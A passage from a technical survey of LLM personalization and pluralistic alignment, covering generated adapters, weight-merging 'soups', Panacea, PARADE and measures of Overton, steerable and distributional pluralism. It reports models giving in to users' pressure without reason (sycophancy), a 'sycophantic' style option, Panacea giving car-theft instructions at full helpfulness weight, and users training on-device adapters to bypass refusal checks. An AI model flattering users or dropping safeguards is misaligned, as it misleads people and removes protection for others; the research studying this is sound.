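The generated adapters have the best averages, but they beat individually trained adapters on only five of the ten tasks tested (the tenth was product ratings). Their lead on writing comes from paraphrasing tweets, and without that task both kinds of adapter average 0.205. Generated adapters thus perform about as well as trained ones and take much less compute to produce. They are only slightly more accurate than prompts containing the user's full history, but they answer more than 11 times as fast.

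Tan and colleagues also tested users whose profiles were unlike those in the training data. For these users, generated adapters did best on film tagging, but prompts containing the user's profile or full history did better on citations and news. Adding more training users made little difference, but drawing them from 50 clusters instead of 10 raised the classification score for these unusual users from about 0.51 to 0.56. A developer who wants to serve minorities should therefore recruit a wider range of people before recruiting a larger number.

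*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) moves adapter generation to the user's device. The hypernetwork encodes the user's data with the model already on the device, using a small adapter to make that model work as a text encoder. It generates a personal adapter once, or at long intervals, and the device can then delete the rest of the hypernetwork.

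### Choosing coefficients for shared models

In the second design, the system stores only a short list of numbers for each user. Ten 16-bit coefficients take up 20 bytes, so a million users need 20 MB plus the shared models. But this design can match only a narrower range of preferences. For the user who likes to tag films "based on a book", no choice of coefficients will reproduce that habit unless a developer has trained a model for it.

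Users could set the numbers themselves with sliders. This is transparent and easy to undo, but few people know what 0.7 for formality will do to an answer. It is easier to choose between two answers. Suppose that a user's satisfaction is μ times helpfulness plus 1 − μ times brevity. One answer is a points more helpful and the other is b points briefer. The user prefers the first answer if

$$\mu > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

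If the gaps are equal, a user who chooses the more helpful answer has a μ above 0.5. A second pair, with b three times as large as a, then tests whether μ is above 0.75. Five such choices from a perfectly consistent user narrow μ to a range about 0.03 wide. Real people contradict themselves and care about more than two things, so they would need more comparisons. Shen and colleagues used 100 choices from each simulated user. Also, μ is a weight in the user's reward, and Kong and colleagues found that such a weight can be a poor merge coefficient.

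*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) replaces the coefficients with a second network, which takes a small set of one user's comparisons and computes factors that multiply the language model's own parameters. Both networks learn together from many users' choices, using a version of DPO. Nobody has to decide in advance which traits users differ in, such as formality or humour, but the user also gets no named setting to inspect or correct.

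Developers can instead search for coefficients by scoring different mixes on validation prompts, as in the selection phase of a rewarded soup. With 20 prompts and three coefficients varied in steps of 10%, a user would have to judge 1,320 answers, which is too many to be practical. A reward model therefore has to judge them instead, and the developer has to train that model on the user's choices.

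### Models trained to accept coefficients

*Personalized Soups* trained its ingredients separately and merged them afterwards. Two methods from 2024 train a model on the mixtures that users will ask for. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, keep one set of weights for each reward and repeat four steps:

1. Draw a random list of coefficients that add up to one.
2. Average the sets of weights with those coefficients.
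3. Have the merged model write an answer, and score it by the rewards weighted with the same coefficients.
4. Adjust all the sets of weights so that the merged model would score higher.

A similar control sets how far the model may depart from the reference model. To save memory, developers can keep separate copies of only some weights. Copying only the attention layers worked nearly as well as copying the whole model and took about 20% of the extra memory. Copying only the last layer gave users much less control.

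Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, use a single adapter. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each the product of one column and one row, scaled by a number called a singular value. Panacea's adapter has eight components for everyone and one more for each of m preferences. Writing u and v for the columns and rows, and λ_i for the user's coefficient for preference i, the delta for a weight matrix is

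$$\delta(\lambda) = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \sigma_j u_j v_j^{\top} + s \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, u_{8+i}\, v_{8+i}^{\top}$$

Panacea learns the singular values σ_j and the scale s during training, again with random coefficients. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each extra preference adds only 8,192 numbers. The division into shared and separate parts resembles DisAlign's, but Panacea learns it from the start.

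Panacea and Conditional Language Policy still have the form of a soup, a weighted average of models' weights. Because Panacea's coefficients add up to one, its delta is exactly the weighted average of m deltas, one for each user who cares about a single preference. The same holds for Conditional Language Policy when the control for departing from the reference model is fixed. If these models do better than rewarded soups, averaging weights can't be the only reason rewarded soups do worse. The models averaged in rewarded soups must have lacked training for the mixtures between them.

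The two papers do report better results. Wang and colleagues used small T5 models, mostly with 220 million weights, to summarise news. One reward measured consistency with the article and tended to favour short summaries. The other two measured overlap with a reference summary and general quality, and favoured longer ones. The full version of Conditional Language Policy beat rewarded soups at every intermediate weighting of the three rewards. Soups won only when all the weight was on one reward, in which case a soup is a model trained on that reward alone. No human raters took part, but in a separate test with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the full version's win rate was 4.9 percentage points above that of the soups, and the version with separate attention layers led them by 9.5 points.

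Panacea's results depend on how developers trained the models. The table gives the hypervolume (higher is better), which is comparable only within a row.

| Preferences | Training | Rewarded soup | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Reinforcement learning | 519 | 840 |
| Helpful, harmless | DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | Reinforcement learning | 13,519 | 17,097 |
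| Helpful, harmless, concise | DPO | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Ten styles of chat | Imitating sample answers | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The gains were small with DPO, which much of the research on merging values uses. The twelvefold improvement in the last row, which Zhong and colleagues call an order of magnitude, corresponds to a front that reaches about 28% further in each dimension, because hypervolume in ten dimensions multiplies ten lengths. On the tests with three, four and five styles, the advantage per dimension is 20% to 33%. The tests with chat styles also measured how well each model predicted sample answers, and nobody judged answers that the models wrote.

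### A compromise that neither parent would write

Training on mixtures matters most when the best compromise is a new kind of answer. Wang and colleagues give an example in which two rewards assign these scores to three possible answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Equal average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Answer C is the best compromise. With no penalty for diverging from the reference model, a model trained only on reward 1 always answers A, and one trained only on reward 2 always answers B. Mixing their outputs can't produce C, and a rewarded soup failed to learn C in an experiment. Conditional Language Policy learned it because it was trained with equal coefficients.

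With the usual KL penalty, perfectly trained models keep the information. If β is 0.05 and the reference model gives all three answers the same probability, each model picks C only 0.7% of the time, but the equal-weight product of the two models picks it 99% of the time. The compromise then depends on how accurately each model ranks an answer it almost never gives, and real training includes few such answers. Wang and colleagues prove an error bound for mixed outputs that grows as the two models' answers overlap less. Models trained for groups with opposed values are likely to overlap little on contested questions, so a compromise on those questions may need joint training. Those are also the questions on which the groups would find it hardest to agree on how to conduct that training.

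### Whether the slider does what the user expects

A useful slider should change answers gradually and in the intended direction. Conditional Language Policy came close to this on average. Its summaries spread along the Pareto front after 10,000 training steps, while a model that received the coefficients as text in its prompt took 60,000 steps to show much variation and still had a narrower range after 90,000. Changing the coefficients in the prompt had almost no effect on the smallest T5 model, which has 60 million weights, but worked much better on the one with 770 million. All these models are very small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence against telling a large model how concise to be.

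In Panacea's test of helpful, harmless and concise answers, most of the rewarded soups clustered in one corner of the front, so many different settings gave a user nearly the same behaviour. Panacea's own results were spread more evenly. However, on the two-preference test with Llama-2 and reinforcement learning, they were spaced less evenly than the soups, with a spacing score of 275.7 compared with 90.4 (lower is more even).

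Uneven scales can spoil a slider even if training works perfectly. Take the two-group example from the section on fairness rules, and let w be the slider's setting for the first reward. If both rewards have the same scale, the best merge coefficient is w. If the first reward has nine times the scale, it becomes

$$\lambda = \frac{9w}{9w + (1-w)}$$

Moving the slider from 0 to 0.1 then raises λ from 0 to 0.5, while moving it from 0.5 to 1 raises λ only from 0.9 to 1. The user would see half the possible change in the first tenth of the slider and very little in the second half. Developers can correct this by measuring behaviour at several settings and relabelling the scale so that equal steps produce equal changes. They would need to repeat this for different kinds of prompt, because the fronts in these papers are averages over many prompts. A smooth average can hide sudden changes in single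 answers, as it did in Rame and colleagues' summaries of the Malawi story.

Neither paper reports a test in which users moved a slider and said whether the answers changed as they expected. Such a test would be inexpensive and would address this design's main promise more directly than measuring hypervolume again.

### Limits on personal settings

Personalization can lock in preferences that people don't endorse on reflection. For example, a journalist who regrets her old sensational headlines would get an adapter that writes more of them. That adapter would do well on LaMP, where models score higher for reproducing what the user wrote. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people's interests change and can conflict over time, but they leave for future work the question of which parts of a user's history to use. Coefficients are less prone to this problem because a user can change them in seconds.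 Adapters generated from a written profile are a reasonable compromise. A trained adapter has no readable text for the journalist to edit, but she could read her profile, delete the line about sensational headlines and generate a new adapter.

Adapters also raise a privacy problem, because they hold patterns from a person's private history. One PEFT Per User and Personalized Pieces both warn that a personalized model might inadvertently reveal personal details. Both papers respond that users can keep their own adapters, whereas retrieval sends part of the history to the model's operator with each request. But for six of the seven tasks in the first table, the best score came from combining an adapter with retrieval, so users who want those scores have to give up that protection.

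Sharing pieces of an adapter is riskier than keeping it private. Tan and colleagues found that sharers could release as little as 20% of their pieces with little effect on other users' results, but they didn't measure how much an attacker could learn from the released pieces. A list of coefficients reveals far less about a person, although a high coefficient for a particular religion's values would be sensitive on its own.

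A model that adapts to what a user approves of may also learn to agree with the user's mistakes. One of the ten styles in Panacea's largest test was "sycophantic", so a user could have chosen flattery directly. A developer can at least remove an explicit option, whereas an adapter trained on approval may flatter without anyone having asked for it. Even with "sycophantic" removed, "pleasant" and "uplifting", which were also among the ten, could bring some flattery back. A user's preferences can reasonably change the tone of a doctor's warning but shouldn't remove it. Developers could test for flattery by asking the same factual questions with and without a user's settings and checking whether the facts change.

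Users' wishes are a poor guide to setting limits that protect other people. When Zhong and colleagues asked Panacea how a car can be stolen, it refused with all the weight on harmlessness, but with all the weight on helpfulness it gave instructions and a reminder to keep one's car secure. They defend the wide range by pointing out that children need very safe assistants while chemists understand the hazards of their work. That is a good reason to offer different settings, but a thief could also use the chemist's setting. Wang and colleagues warn that adjustable models are more likely to break social norms and call for vetting and adversarial testing.

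An operator could set a minimum for the safety coefficient, such as 0.4, and let users divide the remaining 0.6. This limits the weights, but it doesn't guarantee any particular behaviour. Kong and colleagues found that safe and risky prompts need different coefficients, so a minimum high enough to stop the car thief might make the model refuse harmless questions. A separate check on every answer, outside the user's control, would let the operator keep the minimum low.

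Such a check works only while the operator runs the model. If the model and the personal adapter are both on the user's device, the operator can't inspect either, and the user can train the adapter to ignore refusals or switch off the check. Keeping adapters private therefore makes it harder to enforce limits on them. Privacy can come first for a setting such as brevity, where a bad choice affects only the user. But the risk of dangerous instructions gives the operator a strong reason to keep the model on its own servers, even though users then have to trust the operator with their data.

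## Which kinds of pluralism a merged model can deliver

Letting users choose their own coefficients and giving everyone the same merge are both ways to try to respect differences in values, but they aim at different results. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three such aims, which it calls Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Merging suits steerable pluralism. It needs extra prompting or training to produce Overton pluralism, and it does not produce distributional pluralism even when the merge works perfectly.

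### Three definitions and one question

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Let R be the set of question–answer pairs (x, y) in which the answer is reasonable, meaning that the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive or that a large part of the population would agree with it. The window for question x is then

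$$W(x) = \{\, y : (x,y) \in R \,\}$$

and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x). One answer can satisfy this definition by bringing all the reasonable answers together.

Steerable pluralism requires a list of attributes, such as cultures, schools of thought or particular values. For every attribute a on the list, the model's answer M(x, a) must faithfully reflect a. Distributional pluralism requires a reference population G, and the model must give each answer as often as that population does:

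$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey paper from October 2026, keeps these definitions and applies them to whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its hypothetical population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does |
|---|---|
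| Overton | Sets out all three positions in one answer |
| Steerable | When told to put people with limited mobility first, explains and follows that priority |
| Distributional | Over many conversations, gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time |

A merged model that always recommended expansion with exemptions might be a good compromise, yet it would fail all three tests.

Researchers disagree about whether personalization counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as steerable pluralism and lists Jang and colleagues' work among the methods for achieving it. The October survey treats personalization as a related but separate subject, because accurately predicting one user's wishes doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. Under this narrower definition, most of the evidence for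 soups isn't about pluralism.

The survey covers 70 works and finds 29 that aim at one of the three kinds of pluralism and also name the people whose judgments define success. It discusses DisAlign and cites *Geometry of Values*, but neither is among the 29. It also says developers can introduce preferences through the prompt, the training or the combination of outputs, but it does not list merging weights.

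### Steering with coefficients

A soup with adjustable coefficients is steerable almost by construction, since an operator can choose a different mix for each user or group without retraining anything. Sorensen and colleagues name soups as a promising way to let users move between objectives, and they supply a test. Let f be a trade-off that some user wants, and M_f the model at the setting meant for f. No other setting should serve that user better:

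$$f(M_f) \ge f(M_{f'}) \quad \text{for every other trade-off } f'$$

A soup can fail this test even if every merge is sound. In the earlier slider example, where one reward has nine times the scale of the other, someone who weights the two equally needs a coefficient of 0.9. If the operator used her stated weights, she would get 0.5, and the 0.9 setting meant for someone who cares mostly about the first reward would suit her better.

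Steering towards a group needs a stricter test, because a model can move in the right direction and overshoot. The October survey proposes measuring the distance from the group's recorded answers before and after steering:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

Here P₀ is the model's behaviour without steering, P_{s=g} is its behaviour when steered to group g, and P_H^g is how the group's members answer. Suppose 70% of a group says yes to a question, the unsteered model says yes 50% of the time, and the steered model says yes 99% of the time. Steering has made a majority view look nearly unanimous, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 29, so Δ is negative.

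A merge can correct this overshooting. If the logits stay linear in the weights, adding the group's delta with a coefficient of about 0.18 gives the right figure of 70%. Other questions may need other coefficients, so the operator would have to choose the one that fits best on average. The soup experiments described so far mostly measured qualities of answers, so they don't show how often such overshooting happens with groups.

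Merging adds little for a group that already has its own model, because giving that model a coefficient of 1 just returns it. Merging mainly benefits people whose values fall between those of the groups, or who belong to several groups at once.

### Getting one answer to list several views

Averaging models' weights gives no reason to expect the merged model to set out several positions in an answer. A perfect merge would follow the weighted product of its parents' predictions, which can strengthen a habit the parents share but can't add one they lack.

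Suppose that two groups' models each write a balanced overview 2% of the time, their own group's view 97% of the time and the other group's view 1% of the time. The equal-weight product over whole answers gives the overview a probability of about 9%. If each model instead wrote the overview 20% of the time and its own group's view 79% of the time, that probability would be 53%. Both figures are optimistic, because a merge at best follows the product token by token, which can miss a balanced answer, as in the earlier "People disagree" example.

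Many chat models already present several perspectives to some degree. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* mentions the view that ordinary alignment is compatible with Overton pluralism, since longer answers typically include a few perspectives. But training on one group's preferences may weaken this tendency if the group's members pick answers that take their side. Before merging, developers would need to check whether each value-specific model still presents several perspectives.

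The simplest remedy is to prompt the merged model to present the main views. *Modular Pluralism* tested such a prompt on unmerged models and found no stable improvement. The answers often followed a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template. Human raters and GPT-4 both preferred answers in which the base model summarised comments from separate community models.

Training is more reliable but takes more work. Sorensen and colleagues suggest collecting a batch of reasonable answers and training a model to write a synthesis of them. Value-specific models are a convenient source of these answers. A developer could draw one from each, have a person or another model combine them, and fine-tune the merged model on the results. The merge would then be little more than a starting point for training. A developer could also skip the group models, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large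 Language Models* does.

Whatever the method, a longer list isn't necessarily a better one. The October survey uses two measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{supported views in the answer}}{\text{all supported views}}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{\text{supported views in the answer}}{\text{all views in the answer}}$$

If people hold five views on a question and an answer lists four views, three of which people hold, its coverage is 60% (three of five) and its validity is 75% (three of four). A model can raise its coverage by listing more views, but validity drops if it pads the answer with positions that nobody holds. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, where an answer presents a fringe view and a widely held one as equals. They suggest stating how much support each view has.

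Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and groups may disagree about that too. The survey found four eligible works on it, all of which used a whole population as their reference. None tested whether an answer covers the views that a particular group considers reasonable.

### Why a perfect compromise misreports the population

Suppose that 70% of a population belongs to a group whose model says yes to a question with probability 0.99. The other 30% belongs to a group whose model says yes with probability 0.01. If the models are accurate, the population says yes

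$$0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 69.6\%$$

of the time. An ideal merge with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 averages the log-odds, which are +4.60 and −4.60:

$$0.7 \times 4.60 - 0.3 \times 4.60 = 1.84$$

Log-odds of 1.84 correspond to a probability of 86%, so the merged model says no only 14% of the time, less than half as often as the population does. The merge has correctly reproduced the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards, but that policy doesn't match the distribution of opinion in the population.

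The mismatch arises because pollsters define public opinion as a sum, while an ideal merge computes a product. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which introduced the OpinionQA test, computes the human distribution by adding up respondents' answers, with weights that correct for sampling bias.

The size of the error depends on how certain the groups' models are. In the next table, the first model assigns the stated probability to yes, and the second assigns the same probability to no.

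| Certainty of each model (%) | Population says yes (%) | Merge with 0.7 and 0.3 says yes (%) | First coefficient that would match the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 0.70 |
| 90 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 0.65 |
| 99 | 69.6 | 86.3 | 0.59 |
| 99.9 | 70.0 | 94.1 | 0.56 |

Population shares work well as coefficients on mild disagreements, but on the questions that divide people most sharply, the merged model exaggerates the majority's share. A developer could correct the result for one question by changing the coefficients, but the correct value differs from question to question (last column), so no fixed merge would match the population on all of them.

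These figures also assume that the model picks its answers at random according to their probabilities. If the operator sets it to always choose the most likely token, it answers yes every time.

### Sampling one group's model for each answer

A simple procedure does match the population. For each answer, the system draws a group at random, with probabilities equal to the groups' population shares, and lets that group's model write the whole answer. The result is

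$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g\, P_g(y \mid x)$$

where w_g is group g's share. In the example, this gives 69.6%. The random draw has to cover the whole answer, since switching models between tokens could produce a text that begins with one group's premises and ends with the other's conclusion. Only one model runs at a time, so the computation is the same as for a soup. The operator does have to store the separate models, which is cheap if they are LoRA adapters.

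A developer who wants a single set of weights could generate many answers this way and train one model to imitate them. Sorensen and colleagues point out that the usual training objective for language models rewards giving each answer as often as it occurs in the data. The model could therefore learn the 70–30 split, but changing the split would require new training.

Sampling is only as accurate as the models it draws from. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* raises this objection to the community models in *Modular Pluralism*. Alignment training seems to make models too certain. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers before and after such training with survey answers from several countries. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two rose for every model and country they tested. For Americans' answers, it rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-weight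 version of LLaMA-2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. Suppose that in the 70–30 example the larger group says yes 80% of the time and the smaller group 20%, but training has pushed their models to 99% and 1%. The population then says yes 62% of the time, while sampling gives 69.6% and the merge gives 86%.

The formula's shares work only if everyone belongs to exactly one group, so developers can't simply add a religious community alongside a region where some of its members live. Equal weights don't solve this, because the result then depends on how developers draw the groups. The version of Modular Pluralism that *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) used for comparison weighted all communities equally, which is accurate only if they are the same size.

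A correct overall figure can also hide errors about the groups. In an example from the October survey, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group choose an answer, and a model swaps the two percentages. The overall figure is still correct at 50%, but the model misrepresents both groups.

A model that gives each answer as often as the population does is useful for simulating a survey but poorly suited to advising individuals. If 30% of people hold a minority view, about three users in ten would get that view by chance, with no sign that most people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues add that such a model repeats harmful opinions as often as the population holds them, unless developers first restrict it to reasonable answers.

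### Composed weights and opinion surveys

No published experiment appears to have merged models trained separately for different groups and then compared the merged model's answers with the population's. The closest is *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Its system, PARADE, builds a model for one kind of survey respondent by adding adapters, and it deals with people's recorded opinions rather than qualities of answers.

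PARADE has one LoRA adapter for each value of each demographic attribute, such as "woman" or a particular country. The training has two stages:

1. A shared adapter learns how to answer survey questions. Cao and colleagues remove the respondents' details and replace their answers with randomly chosen valid ones, so that the adapter learns the format without learning any opinions.
2. The demographic adapters learn from real answers. For each respondent, the system activates the adapters that match the person's profile and trains them together, with one learned coefficient per attribute. A penalty discourages them from relearning what the shared adapter already holds.

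With two genders, six age bands and 60 countries, PARADE would need 68 demographic adapters, one for each gender, age band and country, instead of one for each of the 720 possible profiles. It can also answer for a profile missing from the training data, as long as the data include that profile's gender, age band and country.

The justification for adding the adapters is a product rule. If the attributes are independent of one another among people who give the same answer, then for a profile g with |g| attributes

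$$p(y \mid x, g) \;\propto\; \frac{\prod_{a \in g} p(y \mid x, a)}{p_0(y \mid x)^{|g|-1}}$$

where p₀ is the answer distribution without any demographic information. Suppose that half of all people say yes to a question, but 70% of women and 80% of villagers do. The odds for a village woman are then (7/3) × 4 = 9.3, or 90%. A soup that averaged the two models would give only 75%, less than the figure for villagers alone.

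A product is suitable here because the attributes all describe the same person. To estimate what a whole population thinks, PARADE builds a model for each sampled respondent, records one answer per question from each model, and counts the answers. It therefore samples among models, as in the previous section, and uses merging only to build each respondent's model.

The table gives results on the World Values Survey for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy is how often the system predicts a respondent's answer. The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its answers and the real ones (lower is better).

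| Method | Accuracy (%) | Divergence from the population |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 37.9 | 0.458 |
| Respondent's profile in the prompt | 37.4 | 0.361 |
| Ordinary LoRA adapter | 48.1 | 0.334 |
| CuMA | 46.6 | 0.247 |
| PARADE | 48.4 | 0.181 |

The ordinary adapter and PARADE are equally accurate within the margin of error, but PARADE's divergence is only slightly more than half the adapter's. Predicting individuals' answers well evidently doesn't guarantee the right spread of answers, which is a reason to test steerable and distributional pluralism separately. On the second benchmark, SocioBench, the rival method SimVBG, rather than PARADE, matched the population best with one of the three models tested.

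These results show that developers can usefully combine weights for different attributes when they train them together. They don't show whether merging works for adapters trained separately, or for two groups that disagree. Adapters suitable for testing this already exist. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) matches ten adapters from the OpinionGPT project, each trained on a Reddit community associated with one demographic group, to respondents in the World Values Survey. Where the groups don't overlap, researchers could merge those adapters in proportion to the groups' sizes and compare the merge with sampling.

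### Whether the model should show the disagreement

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that all three kinds of pluralism overlook what happens within a single conversation. Developers check for them across a whole set of answers, but each user sees only the answers to their own messages, and chatbots trained on human approval tend to agree with whoever is speaking. A system may therefore express every view somewhere without showing any user a view other than their own. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that a pluralistic model must keep disagreement visible within the conversation by marking its view as one among several, pointing out when the user's claim conflicts with other reasonable views, and changing its position only for a reason.

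To measure this, they wrote 198 two-message conversations about subjects such as health, money and relationships. The user first makes a debatable claim and then presses for agreement without offering new evidence. In one, the user calls mandatory voting authoritarian and then tells the model not to present both sides. Three annotators from outside the research team coded the answers. A response under pressure scores

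$$S \times G \times \tilde{R}$$

where S is 1 if the model marks its view as partial and G is 1 if it names the conflict. The last factor is 1 if the model holds its position with a justification or changes it for a stated reason, and 0 if it simply gives in, with values in between for mixed cases.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user under pressure (%) | 73.2 | 81.4 |
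| Changes of position that gave a good reason (%) | 18.4 | 11.2 |
| Changes of position that simply gave in (%) | 49.1 | 62.3 |
| Average score (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative, and some of its design choices lower the scores. The score multiplies three factors, so a single missing element gives a zero. Averaging them would have given Claude 0.34. Annotators also counted ambiguous cases as giving in. In a third of the conversations, the user's claim was broadly correct, as when an employee plans to document extra duties and raise them with the personnel department, so moving towards the user's position may be the right response. Neither system tested was a merged model, and the GPT-4o version dated from May 2024.

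The argument still bears on merging, because users may be able to change a merged model's answers more easily. In the 70–30 example, if a user's insistence on "no" lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 3 in every model, the majority group's model still says yes 83% of the time. The merged model starts closer to even odds, with log-odds of 1.84, so its probability of saying yes drops from 86% to 24%. No experiment has tested this, but the one by Vishwarupe and colleagues would be easy to repeat with a merged model and its parent models.

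The best reply is that sycophancy, which Vishwarupe and colleagues attribute to pluralism, is a separate fault. It is also bad in a model that serves one homogeneous group, and developers can train against it however they handle values. Some uses also don't require the model to argue. A Catholic who asks for a Catholic answer has chosen a perspective, and supplying it isn't sycophancy. A model must also be able to state other reasonable views before it can point them out, so it needs the coverage that Overton pluralism demands. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept much of this. They regard the existing aims as necessary, warn against using their score as a training target because models would learn to produce empty disclaimers, and admit that their rubric reflects academic ideas of what counts as a good reason.

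The reply works for models that people choose for themselves. It is weaker for a single merged model that everybody has to use, because a member of the 30% minority gets the majority's answer and can't tell that the groups disagreed. The merged model may not be able to report the disagreement either, since its 86% could come from two groups that are nearly certain and opposed, or from two that both lean mildly towards yes. The separate models preserve this difference, because in the opposed case one assigns yes a probability of 99% and the other 1%. An operator who kept them could run them on sensitive questions and have the system report the disagreement whenever their answers diverge.
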